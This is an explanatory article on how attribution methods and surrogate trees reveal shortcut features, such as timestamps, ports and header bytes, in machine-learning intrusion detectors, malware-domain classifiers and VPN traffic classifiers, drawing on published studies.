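# How explanation methods expose shortcuts in intrusion detectors and malware-domain classifiers

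## How the detectors work and what a shortcut is

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) labels the traffic on a computer network as benign or as an attack. A malware-domain classifier looks only at the domain names that machines on the network request, and tries to pick out the ones that malware generated. Researchers have built many detectors of both kinds with machine learning and often report accuracies above 99%. Explanation methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They have since shown that several of these detectors relied on shortcuts, which are features unrelated to the attack, such as a counter in the packet header, the hour of recording or a "www." at the start of a name.

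### What an intrusion detector receives

Computers exchange data in packets. A packet has a header, which carries the sender's and receiver's addresses along with protocol settings, and a payload, which carries the content. A NIDS usually sits at a gateway or router, where packets already pass through. Some detectors take the packets' bytes as input. Most research uses flows. A flow is all the packets of one network conversation, usually summarized as a single row of statistics such as duration and packet sizes. Routers can export these rows in formats like NetFlow, or researchers can compute them later from a capture, a continuous recording of traffic in a PCAP file. Public datasets tend to include the finished rows, so researchers can train a detector without looking at a packet.

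The rows record more than how the traffic behaved. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, audited a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices that describes each flow in 98 columns. They set aside 17 administrative columns and sorted the other 81 into two groups. Fifty-five describe the traffic's behaviour, such as volumes, durations, packet sizes and gaps between packets. The remaining 26 give the machines' addresses and hardware makers, the ports, details of the application and protocol, and the absolute times when packets arrived.

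Traditional detectors such as Snort and Suricata compare traffic with signatures, which are rules written for known attacks, so they miss attacks for which no rule exists. Machine learning offers two alternatives. A supervised classifier trains on labelled flows and learns whatever combination of features separates the attacks from the rest. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. But Campos (2026) points out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that rare but harmless behaviour also sets off false alarms, and that an attack already under way during training can become part of the baseline.

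### How malware finds its operator

Malware on an infected machine needs instructions from its operator, such as the address of a website to flood. If it carried one fixed server address, defenders could block that address and cut the machine off. To avoid this, some malware contains a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which produces a long list of domain names from a seed the operator also knows. The operator runs the same algorithm in advance and registers one of the names. The infected machine queries the names one after another until it reaches the registered one, and the domain name system answers with the server's address. The other names are unregistered, so each query for one of them comes back as a non-existent domain (NXD). *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) explains that this favours the operator, because defenders have to block every name on the list and the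 operator has to register only one.

Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, counted more than 149 million distinct domain names from 148 malware families for the years 2017 to 2025. They used DGArchive, a repository that reproduces the output of known domain-generation algorithms. Most families string characters together. Qadars, for example, makes twelve letters and digits and adds .com, .net, .org or .top. Fifteen families build names from words instead.

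Blocklists struggle to keep up with this, so defenders train classifiers that can classify names they haven't seen before. Many of these classifiers look only at NXDs. An infected machine usually makes several failed queries before it reaches the registered name, which gives defenders a chance to find it before it receives any orders. Only about a tenth of all queries fail, so there is less data to process, and failed queries reveal less about users. The choice also matters for training. Drichel and Meyer warn that taking benign examples from public rankings of popular websites could mislead a classifier, because those sites are all registered and most DGA names are not.

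A context-less classifier uses only the domain name, not who queried it or how often. In the invented domain login.quarrymoth.co.uk, "co.uk" is the public suffix, under which members of the public can register names. The part the owner registers, "quarrymoth", is the effective second-level domain, or e2LD. The owner can add, drop or rename subdomains such as "login" at will, and could also have registered "quarrymoth" under another suffix, such as .com or .net.

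### What the scores measure

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows, 100 of which belong to attacks, with these results:

| | Flagged as attack | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 80 | 20 |
| Benign flows | 99 | 9,801 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here (80 + 9,801) / 10,000 = 98.8%. The true-positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is the share of malicious samples the detector caught, or 80 / 100 = 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign samples it wrongly flagged, or 99 / 9,900 = 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, or 80 / 179 = 44.7%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 57.3% here.

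A program that labeled every flow benign would be 99.0% accurate, slightly better than this detector, but would catch no attacks. Averages over several types of attack can also mislead. In one of Campos's tests, on a public dataset with nine attack types, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) had a recall of 80.5% when common classes counted for more and 38.2% when every class counted equally.

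### Shortcuts and their neighbours

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not what makes the sample malicious, so the prediction fails when conditions change. The idea is easiest to see in photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag near the edge, and the classifier relied on it. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its prediction changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network with similarly high accuracy relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to it. The pictures came from Flickr,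 where horse photographs often carried a copyright mark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the competition's organisers and participants overlooked this for many years.

The term "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to several failures that researchers had studied separately under names such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". The paper sorts the rules a model might learn by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut rule works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three. Researchers usually test a model on a randomly chosen part of the dataset that was held out from training, which catches overfitting but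 cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

Papers often use the terms "spurious correlation", "shortcut" and "out-of-distribution failure" loosely. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a survey of common research errors, gives the example of a dataset in which a large fraction of the attacks come from one region of the network. The link between address and label is a spurious correlation in the data. It becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on the address, a distinction made in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). If the model then misses an attack from another region, that is an out-of-distribution failure.

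Such failures also happen without any obvious shortcut. Lee and colleagues trained domain classifiers on names from one year and tested them on names from later years. The classifiers missed more and more malicious domains as new domain-generation algorithms appeared. They also raised more false alarms because legitimate naming habits had changed.

Training looks for a predictor *f* with a low expected loss on the training distribution *P*, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is the input, Y the true label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same R. One predictor might rely on addresses and another on traffic patterns. Both would score about the same on the held-out test, and an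 arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which one the researcher gets.

Researchers disagree about whether shortcuts are a form of underspecification. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, treat shortcuts, spurious correlations and out-of-distribution failures all as signs of it. A later essay by Willinger, Gupta and colleagues (2023), *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)*, compares shortcuts to cheating, out-of-distribution weakness to rote learning and spurious correlations to lucky guesses. D'Amour and colleagues use a stricter definition. If the address predicts the label better than the traffic does, the best-scoring model has to use the address, and they count this as a structural fault, separate from underspecification. The distinction affects the remedy. Retraining on the same data will reproduce a structural fault, and removing the shortcut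 will lower the test score. In the underspecified case, a better model with the same score exists, and the difficulty is steering the training towards it.

### Why network data invite shortcuts

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning, which worked well for tasks like spam filtering and product recommendation, was so seldom used in working intrusion detectors. They argued that learning algorithms are good at recognising more of what they have already seen, while an intrusion detector has to find attacks nobody has seen. Ordinary traffic also varies enormously, mistakes can do serious harm, and operators can't tell from an alert about unusual activity whether that activity is hostile. Sommer and Paxson urged researchers to find out why a detector works before trusting its detection rate.

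Real traffic exposes what users do and how companies run their networks, so its owners rarely share it. Jacobs and colleagues note that the public datasets are mostly synthetic, collected from small testbeds, or made much less useful by anonymisation. Traffic is also hard to label, because it takes an expert to tell what a flow is doing, whereas almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a horse. The practical solution is for researchers to stage the attacks themselves, so that they can label the traffic based on which machine attacked and when.

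A model can do the same. In the dataset that Roy and Minu audited, 677,429 of the 680,865 attack flows (99.5%) came from a single machine, excluding a spoofing attack that passes other devices' traffic through the attacker. The experimenters also recorded the benign background traffic first and then each type of attack in its own time window, so a model can largely predict the label from the timestamp alone.

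Roy and Minu describe how shortcuts can also arise from the way researchers split the data. One attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set. Campos compared ways of splitting CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset. With random splits, the best binary classifiers reached an F1 of about 0.997. When Campos held out whole attack campaigns, the best F1 was 0.596. Shortcuts don't explain the whole drop. Some of the held-out campaigns used tools that were absent from the training data. Faulty data also explain a good part of the drop, since the same kind of test gave 0.949 on a version of the dataset with corrected labels and flows.

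A result can look suspicious because it is too good. Campos found that a classifier detected cross-site scripting surprisingly often in a dataset whose flow records contain no text, even though the attack hides code in the text sent to a web page. Campos suspects that the classifier had learned some peculiarity of the tool that staged the attack, such as its packet timing, but the scores alone cannot show which feature was responsible.

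### What an adversary changes

Most models make errors when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions and would do badly on unmarked skin. With intrusion and malware detectors, attackers can cause such a change on purpose, by finding the feature a detector depends on and altering it in every attack. The error rate on a test set therefore puts no limit on the error rate in use. Changing the feature can take very little effort with a DGA, since one edit to the algorithm alters every name that future copies of the malware will generate. Arp and colleagues add that a model that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade.

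This also affects what should count as a shortcut. Drichel and Meyer observe that the last part of a domain name, such as .com, is a statistically valid signal, because malicious and benign names differ in it. They still advise against using it, since the attacker can choose another. They acknowledge that leaving out everything an attacker can freely change may also leave out information that would have caught less careful attackers.

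Not every shortcut helps an attacker in this way. A detector that has learned the dates of a recording will fail on any other date, even if no one tries to fool it. But an attacker who can slip samples into the training data can create a shortcut by attaching a harmless-looking mark to samples labelled benign, then exploit it by adding the same mark to an attack.

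## How explanation methods find a shortcut

Since a held-out test can't expose a shortcut, researchers have to find out which features a detector uses. They can't read this from the weights of a neural network or the hundreds of trees in a random forest, as they could from a short list of rules, so they rely on two kinds of explanation. An attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one prediction. A surrogate tree is a small decision tree trained to copy the whole model's outputs, which people can read instead of the model.

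### A detector with three features

Suppose an invented detector receives three features of each flow: its packet rate, its duration and its time-to-live (TTL). TTL is a number in the packet header that every router lowers by one, so that lost packets don't circulate forever. Its value on arrival depends on the sender's operating system and distance, whatever the sender is trying to do, which makes it a likely shortcut. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each feature equal 0 at its usual benign value and 1 at the value it has in one particular attack. The detector computes

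score = 0.05 + 0.10 × rate + 0.50 × TTL + 0.30 × rate × TTL

| Packet rate | TTL | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Benign value | Benign value | 0.05 |
| Attack value | Benign value | 0.15 |
| Benign value | Attack value | 0.55 |
| Attack value | Attack value | 0.95 |

Duration has no effect on the score. The attack scores 0.95 and an ordinary flow scores 0.05, so an attribution method has to divide a difference of 0.90 among the features. Most of it belongs to TTL. But the last term of the formula adds 0.30 only when the rate and the TTL are both unusual, and there is no single correct way to divide that amount between them.

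### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It makes many altered copies of an input by switching randomly chosen features off, and queries the model for its score on each copy. Then it fits a linear function g to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

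Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, z runs over the copies and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations, in practice by capping the number of features. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

With three features, there are only eight possible copies. If switching off a feature halves a copy's weight, the fit gives 0.30 to the packet rate, 0.70 to TTL and 0 to duration. The ranking is right, but the attributions add up to 1.00 when the score rose by only 0.90, because a linear fit can't reproduce the shared term. The attributions also depend on the weighting. If all eight copies count equally, the packet rate gets 0.25 and TTL gets 0.65.

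Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a shortcut in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out messages, but the explanations highlighted words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 57.3%. After they removed many such features and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the version that was less accurate on the web pages.

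"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also tested whether explanations help people notice a shortcut. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw the predictions of a classifier deliberately trained on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. Twelve of them mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and 25 did after seeing LIME's explanations.

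### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theory has an older answer to the problem of shared credit. When several players earn a payout together, the Shapley value gives each player their average contribution over every order in which the players could have joined. Here the features are the players and the model's score is the payout. For a feature i among n features,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

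The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the example, the packet rate raises the score by 0.10 when it is added before TTL and by 0.40 when it is added after. Each case covers half of the orders, so the packet rate's Shapley value is the average, 0.25. TTL raises the score by 0.50 when it is added before the packet rate and by 0.80 when it is added after, so its value is 0.65. Duration's value is 0, and the three values add up to 0.90.

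Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method SHAP on these values. They proved that no other additive attribution has these three properties: the attributions add up to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They also showed that LIME's linear fit returns the Shapley values under one choice of weights. Those weights are infinite for the complete input and for the input with every feature switched off, which forces the fit through both points. This version, Kernel SHAP, works on any model that a researcher can query. But the number of feature combinations doubles with every feature, and it exceeds 10²⁴ for the 81 columns that Roy and Minu sorted. Kernel SHAP therefore samples combinations at random,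 so two runs can give different attributions.

SHAP also has to measure what the detector does when some features are absent. Few detectors accept missing values, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other flows. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over flows that match the known features, but their practical approximations mostly assume that features are independent and skip the matching. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that the two versions agree only if the features are independent, which network features seldom are. Suppose that, in the example's training data, every flow with the attack's duration also had the attack's TTL. With matching, duration would get some credit even though the detector ignores it, because knowing the duration reveals the TTL. A researcher might then suspect the wrong feature. Without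 matching, duration would correctly get no credit, but SHAP would query the detector about flows that never occur.

### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

LIME and Kernel SHAP treat the model as a black box. A researcher who has access to a neural network's weights can also calculate its gradient, which is how steeply the output changes with each feature at the given input. The gradient alone is a poor attribution. For example, if a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, the gradient at a feature value of 2 is zero, even though that feature produced the whole score.

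Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), avoids this by starting from a neutral baseline input x′ and moving in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how far the feature moved:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope for the packet rate is 0.10 + 0.30 × TTL. It rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.40 along the line, so the packet rate gets the average, 0.25. TTL gets 0.65, and the total is again 0.90.

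Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values here, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit, while Shapley values give each number half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Their method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, however many features there are, but it also needs a sensible baseline. A black image works for photographs, but a network flow of all zeros would have no packets, so it couldn't exist. Sarpong and Commey list the average input and a sample from the training data as common alternatives, and each choice can change the attributions.

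Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP works backwards through the network, starting with the output score and dividing it among the neurons in the previous layer, broadly according to how much each one contributed. It then divides those neurons' shares in the same way, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share. *What is relevant in a text document?*, a later application to text, describes the rule that the shares in every layer add up to the original score. A positive share counts for the predicted class and a negative one against it. LRP is fast because it takes a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because the result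 depends on how the network is built.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They want researchers to report their assumptions, such as the baseline or the way they replaced absent features, alongside the attributions.

### LEMNA and the scoring of explanations

Researchers had developed most of these methods on images and text. In 2018 Wenbo Guo and colleagues introduced LEMNA, which they designed for security. Like LIME, it queries the model on altered copies of the input, but it fits a weighted mixture of K linear functions,

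f(x) = Σ πⱼ (βⱼ · x + εⱼ)

where πⱼ is the weight of the j-th function, βⱼ its coefficients and εⱼ random noise. The mixture can follow a decision boundary that bends close to the input. LEMNA also pushes neighbouring features towards similar coefficients, on the reasoning that successive bytes or instructions in a program tend to matter together.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compares LEMNA, then the only explanation technique that researchers had studied for security, with five general methods. The comparison covers four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that finds vulnerable source code. The methods often gave different explanations. For the source-code network, every method produced a different list of the ten most important features.

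To decide which explanations to prefer, Warnecke and colleagues proposed several criteria. Descriptive accuracy measures whether the features an explanation ranks highest really drive the prediction. The researcher removes the k most relevant features, usually by setting them to zero, and records the score of the originally predicted class:

DAₖ = f(x with its k most relevant features set to 0)

If an explanation is good, removing the features it ranks highest makes the score fall quickly. In the example, removing TTL lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.15. If an explanation wrongly ranked duration first, removing duration would leave the score at 0.95.

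Sparsity is about how much an analyst has to read. Warnecke and colleagues rescale the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and measure how many fall close to zero. For one malicious Android app, LRP left 14 features above 0.2 and LEMNA left 2,048. Stability is the average overlap between the top features from repeated runs on the same input, and efficiency is the computing time. These are averages over the four networks:

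| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (1 is best) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

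The first two columns give the area under a curve. For descriptive accuracy, the curve tracks the score as more features disappear.

LEMNA did poorly even though it was designed for security applications, and it took about an hour to explain the largest app. All three black-box methods were unstable and sometimes produced no useful explanation. They need the model to classify some altered copies of an app differently from the original, but for most benign apps in one of the Android datasets, switching features off rarely made the model classify the app as malware. SHAP gave every feature of one such app an attribution of zero.

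Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME if the researcher can only query the model. Their ranking doesn't transfer directly to intrusion detectors, because none of the four networks analysed traffic and many traffic classifiers are forests or boosted trees, which have no useful gradients. SHAP has a variant for tree models, TreeSHAP, which computes its values without random sampling and so avoids the instability in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected in 2017 to tests like descriptive accuracy, because deleting an input's main features may leave it unlike anything in the training data, and the score could drop for that reason alone.

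The explanations revealed shortcuts in all four datasets. The PDF detector gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, and the source-code network gave weight to semicolons and brackets. One Android detector treated an app as benign partly because it used a touchscreen, appeared in the launcher menu and had permission to use the internet, although malicious apps often have the same features.

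### Trustee, a surrogate for the whole model

Jacobs and colleagues consider attributions a poor way to judge a whole model, because the conclusions can depend on which predictions the researcher happened to examine. Their tool, Trustee, extracts a surrogate tree instead. It needs a dataset, normally the one used for training, and a model it can query. It then takes these steps:

1. Run the model on every sample and replace the original labels with the model's outputs, so that the tree learns to copy the model's mistakes as well.
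2. Draw a random sample of size M and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a decision tree on the training part with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the feature and threshold that best separate the labels.
4. Find the test samples on which the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the dataset again with the model's answers. Later trees are then more likely to get them right.
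5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 N times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
6. Prune this tree to the k branches that classify the most samples.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 S times. Compare the S pruned trees in pairs, count how often they make the same decision, and return the tree that agrees most with the others.

Trustee measures fidelity as the F1 score of the tree's classifications against the model's. For models that output a number, it uses R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the tree reproduces. Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with S = 10, N = 50, M = 30% of the dataset and k = 10, which means training 500 trees to obtain one.

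Pruning makes the tree readable, since an unpruned one can have thousands of nodes. Each branch is a rule, such as "TTL above 60 and fewer than three packets", and rules that cover few samples often reflect quirks of the training data. Pruning reduces fidelity somewhat, but even a tree with low overall fidelity can be informative if one branch covers nearly all the samples of one attack.

The final selection guards against an unlucky random sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on the same model without it, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time. The corrections added in step 4 mattered less. They shrank the largest trees by about a fifth and raised fidelity by two or three percentage points, but made no real difference to small trees.

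Trustee presents the tree in a trust report, which supports three checks:

- **Few features.** If a handful of features is enough to classify most of the data, the model may have learned a shortcut. It's also possible that the problem is easy and never needed machine learning.
- **Replaceable features.** The researcher removes the most important features, retrains the model and extracts a new tree, several times over. If the accuracy barely moves, the dataset probably contains many spurious correlations, and the model has switched from one to another.
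- **Unrealistic values.** The report plots the values that the main features take in the dataset. An expert can compare them with real traffic and judge whether the model would cope with realistic samples outside that range.

Trustee doesn't automate any of these judgements, and a tree with perfect fidelity can still use different features from the model it explains. If two features always change together in the dataset, a tree that uses one will match a model that uses the other on every sample. Jacobs and colleagues found a related problem with a VPN detector, whose three-node tree had perfect fidelity but left out much of what the detector could use.

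### A botnet detector that learned the date

*SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in security, includes a worked example of debugging a detector. The example uses CTU-13, a public dataset with about 65 million benign flows and 1.5 million malicious ones. The malicious flows came from virtual machines that the dataset's creators infected with real botnet malware, which puts a computer under an operator's remote control. Each flow has twelve features, including its start time, duration, ports, and packet and byte counts.

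Their detector was a gradient boosting machine, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, which is the average of the share of malicious flows caught and the share of benign flows passed, so guessing gives 50%. They also trained a single nine-node decision tree directly on the data, and it reached 83.6%.

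They explained 140 predictions with SHAP and plotted the attributions together. The detector relied most on the destination port, the source port and the start time. The small tree also used the start time and source port. The start time is a count of seconds since 1970. One flow has the value 1313593252, which is on 17 August 2011, and any flow the detector might see in real use would have a much later one. The source port, which the operating system usually assigns arbitrarily, predicted the label in CTU-13 because the infected virtual machines had used only a small range of ports.

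Nadeem and colleagues then took a benign flow that the detector had classified as malicious with a probability of 65% and changed only its start time, moving it four weeks earlier. The detector now classified it as benign with a probability of 94%. Next they removed the start time and source port from the data and retrained both models. The balanced accuracy of the gradient boosting machine fell to 74.4%, and that of the small tree fell to 58.1%.

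They regard the lower scores as an improvement, since the two features had only made the models look good. This is reasonable, but they didn't test either version on another network, so we don't know how close 74.4% is to what the detector would achieve there. The retraining also didn't remove everything suspicious. The detector had missed one malicious flow largely because it went to port 3389, which remote-desktop software uses. Attackers often target that port, but in CTU-13 mostly benign machines used it. After the retraining, the port still had the largest SHAP attribution for that flow.

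The example also shows how much explanations depend on the method. For one benign flow that the detector had flagged, SHAP gave the most weight to the connection's state, a code for how the exchange had proceeded. LIME gave the state almost no weight and ranked the source port first. LEMNA gave nearly all the weight to a single field that had little weight in SHAP's explanation, though Nadeem and colleagues hadn't tuned LEMNA for this kind of data. Over all 140 flows, SHAP and LIME disagreed on the top three features 25.5% of the time. SHAP's explanation of the flagged flow made sense only after the researchers found that this state appeared almost exclusively in malicious flows in the training data.

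### From explanation to test

The procedure in the botnet example also works for other detectors. An explanation identifies the features that seem to matter. The researcher then uses knowledge of networks and of how the dataset was created to form a hypothesis about why a feature predicts the label. Attribution methods cannot form this hypothesis. High scores for the number of JavaScript elements in a PDF and for its US-letter-sized boxes look the same, and it takes an expert to know that malicious PDFs often contain JavaScript and that paper size has nothing to do with whether a file is malicious.

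The last step is an intervention test, in which the researcher changes the suspected feature and measures what happens to the predictions. This test is necessary because, as Sarpong and Commey stress, most attribution methods calculate an association relative to some reference data, which can differ from the causal effect of changing the feature.

Intervention tests measure different things depending on whether the detector is retrained. Changing a flow's start time and querying the same detector again shows whether that detector relies on the start time. Retraining without the start time shows how well a new model can do with the remaining features, including any other shortcuts among them. The original detector may have depended entirely on the start time even if accuracy stays high after retraining.

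The altered samples also have to be realistic. A flow could have started four weeks earlier, but a flow with more packets than bytes is impossible, and a wrong prediction for it would reveal little. Jacobs and colleagues recommend collecting new data where possible and otherwise altering the existing data carefully.

A single successful test is enough to show that a detector relies on a shortcut. But Jacobs and colleagues warn that a model isn't trustworthy just because Trustee found nothing wrong with it, and that proving an arbitrary black-box model free of such faults remains an unsolved problem.

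## A VPN detector that read packet headers, and later encrypted-traffic models

A virtual private network (VPN) carries a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another server, which hides the sites the user visits from anyone watching the connection. Some network operators want classifiers that detect these tunnels. Other classifiers are meant to identify which website or app produced a stream of encrypted traffic, or whether it came from malware. Shortcuts arise in these tasks as they do in attack detection.

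### A detector that took 784 raw bytes

Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee, their surrogate-tree tool, on a published VPN detector trained on the public ISCX VPN-nonVPN dataset. The detector is a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides small filters along a sequence to detect local patterns it has learned. Its input is 784 bytes from each session, and each byte is a feature with a value from 0 to 255. The published results were 100% precision and 99.9% recall for non-VPN traffic, and 99.9% precision and 100% recall for VPN traffic.

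The surrogate tree has only three decision nodes, yet it agreed with the network on every test sample. It first checks whether byte 49 is 17 or less. About a third of the samples pass this check, and the tree classifies nearly all of them as VPN traffic, using byte 43 to identify the exceptions. It classifies the samples that fail as non-VPN, except for about 1% that it classifies as VPN based on byte 47.

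To find out what these bytes meant, Jacobs and colleagues looked at the raw data. Each input opens with 40 bytes of metadata from the capture file. In the non-VPN samples, an Ethernet header comes next, with the hardware addresses of the receiving and sending machines, and then the IP header. About 90% of the VPN samples have no Ethernet header, so their IP header starts straight away at byte 40. From there on, the same position means different things in the two classes:

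| Byte (counting from 0) | Tree's threshold | Most VPN samples | Non-VPN samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1 | Part of the packet's length | Fourth byte of the receiver's hardware address |
| 47 | 251 | Part of the fragment offset | Second byte of the sender's hardware address |
| 49 | 17 | Protocol number | Fourth byte of the sender's hardware address |

The VPN traffic used either TCP, which has protocol number 6, or UDP, which has number 17. Byte 49 was therefore 17 or less in almost every VPN sample. In the non-VPN samples, its value depended on the experimenters' network cards. Two of their machines had low values there, 13 and 2, so the tree also needed byte 43. These byte values would not help to recognise a VPN on a network where every recording includes Ethernet headers.

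### What the tree left out

Jacobs and colleagues then ran an intervention test. They changed bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN samples to imitate non-VPN samples and queried the same network again. If the network worked the way the tree did, it would now misclassify every VPN sample, but its scores didn't change at all. They went on to alter longer stretches of bytes:

| Bytes altered | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
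|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

The network evidently had other clues. Two sample inputs that Jacobs and colleagues print differ at byte 23, where a capture file records its link type (1 for Ethernet, 101 for bare IP packets). That byte alone would identify most of the VPN samples. The next four bytes hold the time of the first packet. Altering bytes 32 to 63 changed neither field.

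The tree's perfect fidelity doesn't contradict this, because all the clues predict the same class in the unaltered samples. Once byte 49 has separated the classes, adding a redundant clue doesn't improve the tree, so the tree-growing algorithm left out the network's alternatives. Deleting the three bytes would therefore not have fixed the problem, because the network could still use those alternatives.

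The reproduced network started at an F1 of 0.955, below the published scores. Jacobs and colleagues compare the last row to flipping a coin, which fits the recall but not the precision. Together, the recall and precision suggest that the network assigned almost every sample to the same class. The last test is the least realistic, because altering 128 bytes leaves no valid header and also changes legitimate information such as packet size. It shows that the network depended on the first sixth of its input, but not that everything there was a shortcut.

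### Fields that give away the label

Later models have the same problem on a larger scale. ET-BERT (2022) adapts BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. It first learns to restore hidden bytes in unlabelled traffic, a stage called pre-training, and is then fine-tuned on labelled examples of each task. YaTC (2023) does something similar but arranges the bytes like the pixels of an image. Some developers argued that such models could find patterns even in encrypted content, because encryption is not perfectly random.

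Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, first checked whether the usual datasets were encrypted. They classed 98.9% of sessions as unencrypted in ISCX VPN, the dataset behind the VPN detector, and 94.7% in USTC-TFC2016, a popular malware dataset. They looked for protocols such as TLS, which secures most web traffic, so they may have counted traffic encrypted in other ways as unencrypted. Even so, models that seemed to classify encrypted content had often been trained on unencrypted data.

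They therefore built a new dataset, CipherSpectrum. It covers 40 web domains, with 1,000 sessions per domain for each of the three main encryption methods in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol. That makes 120,000 sessions. They also drew up a list of fields that could reveal the label:

| Field | Why it can predict the label |
|---|---|
| Hardware addresses, IP addresses, ports | They identify the machines and services in the recording |
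| Server name | The browser often sends the site's name unencrypted, and dataset creators use it to label the traffic |
| IP identification number, header checksum, TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers | They depend on random starting values and change gradually, so packets from one session look alike |
| TCP timestamps, TCP window size | They reflect the time of recording and the state of the network |

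None of the 27 or so earlier studies they surveyed had masked the session-specific fields in the last two rows.

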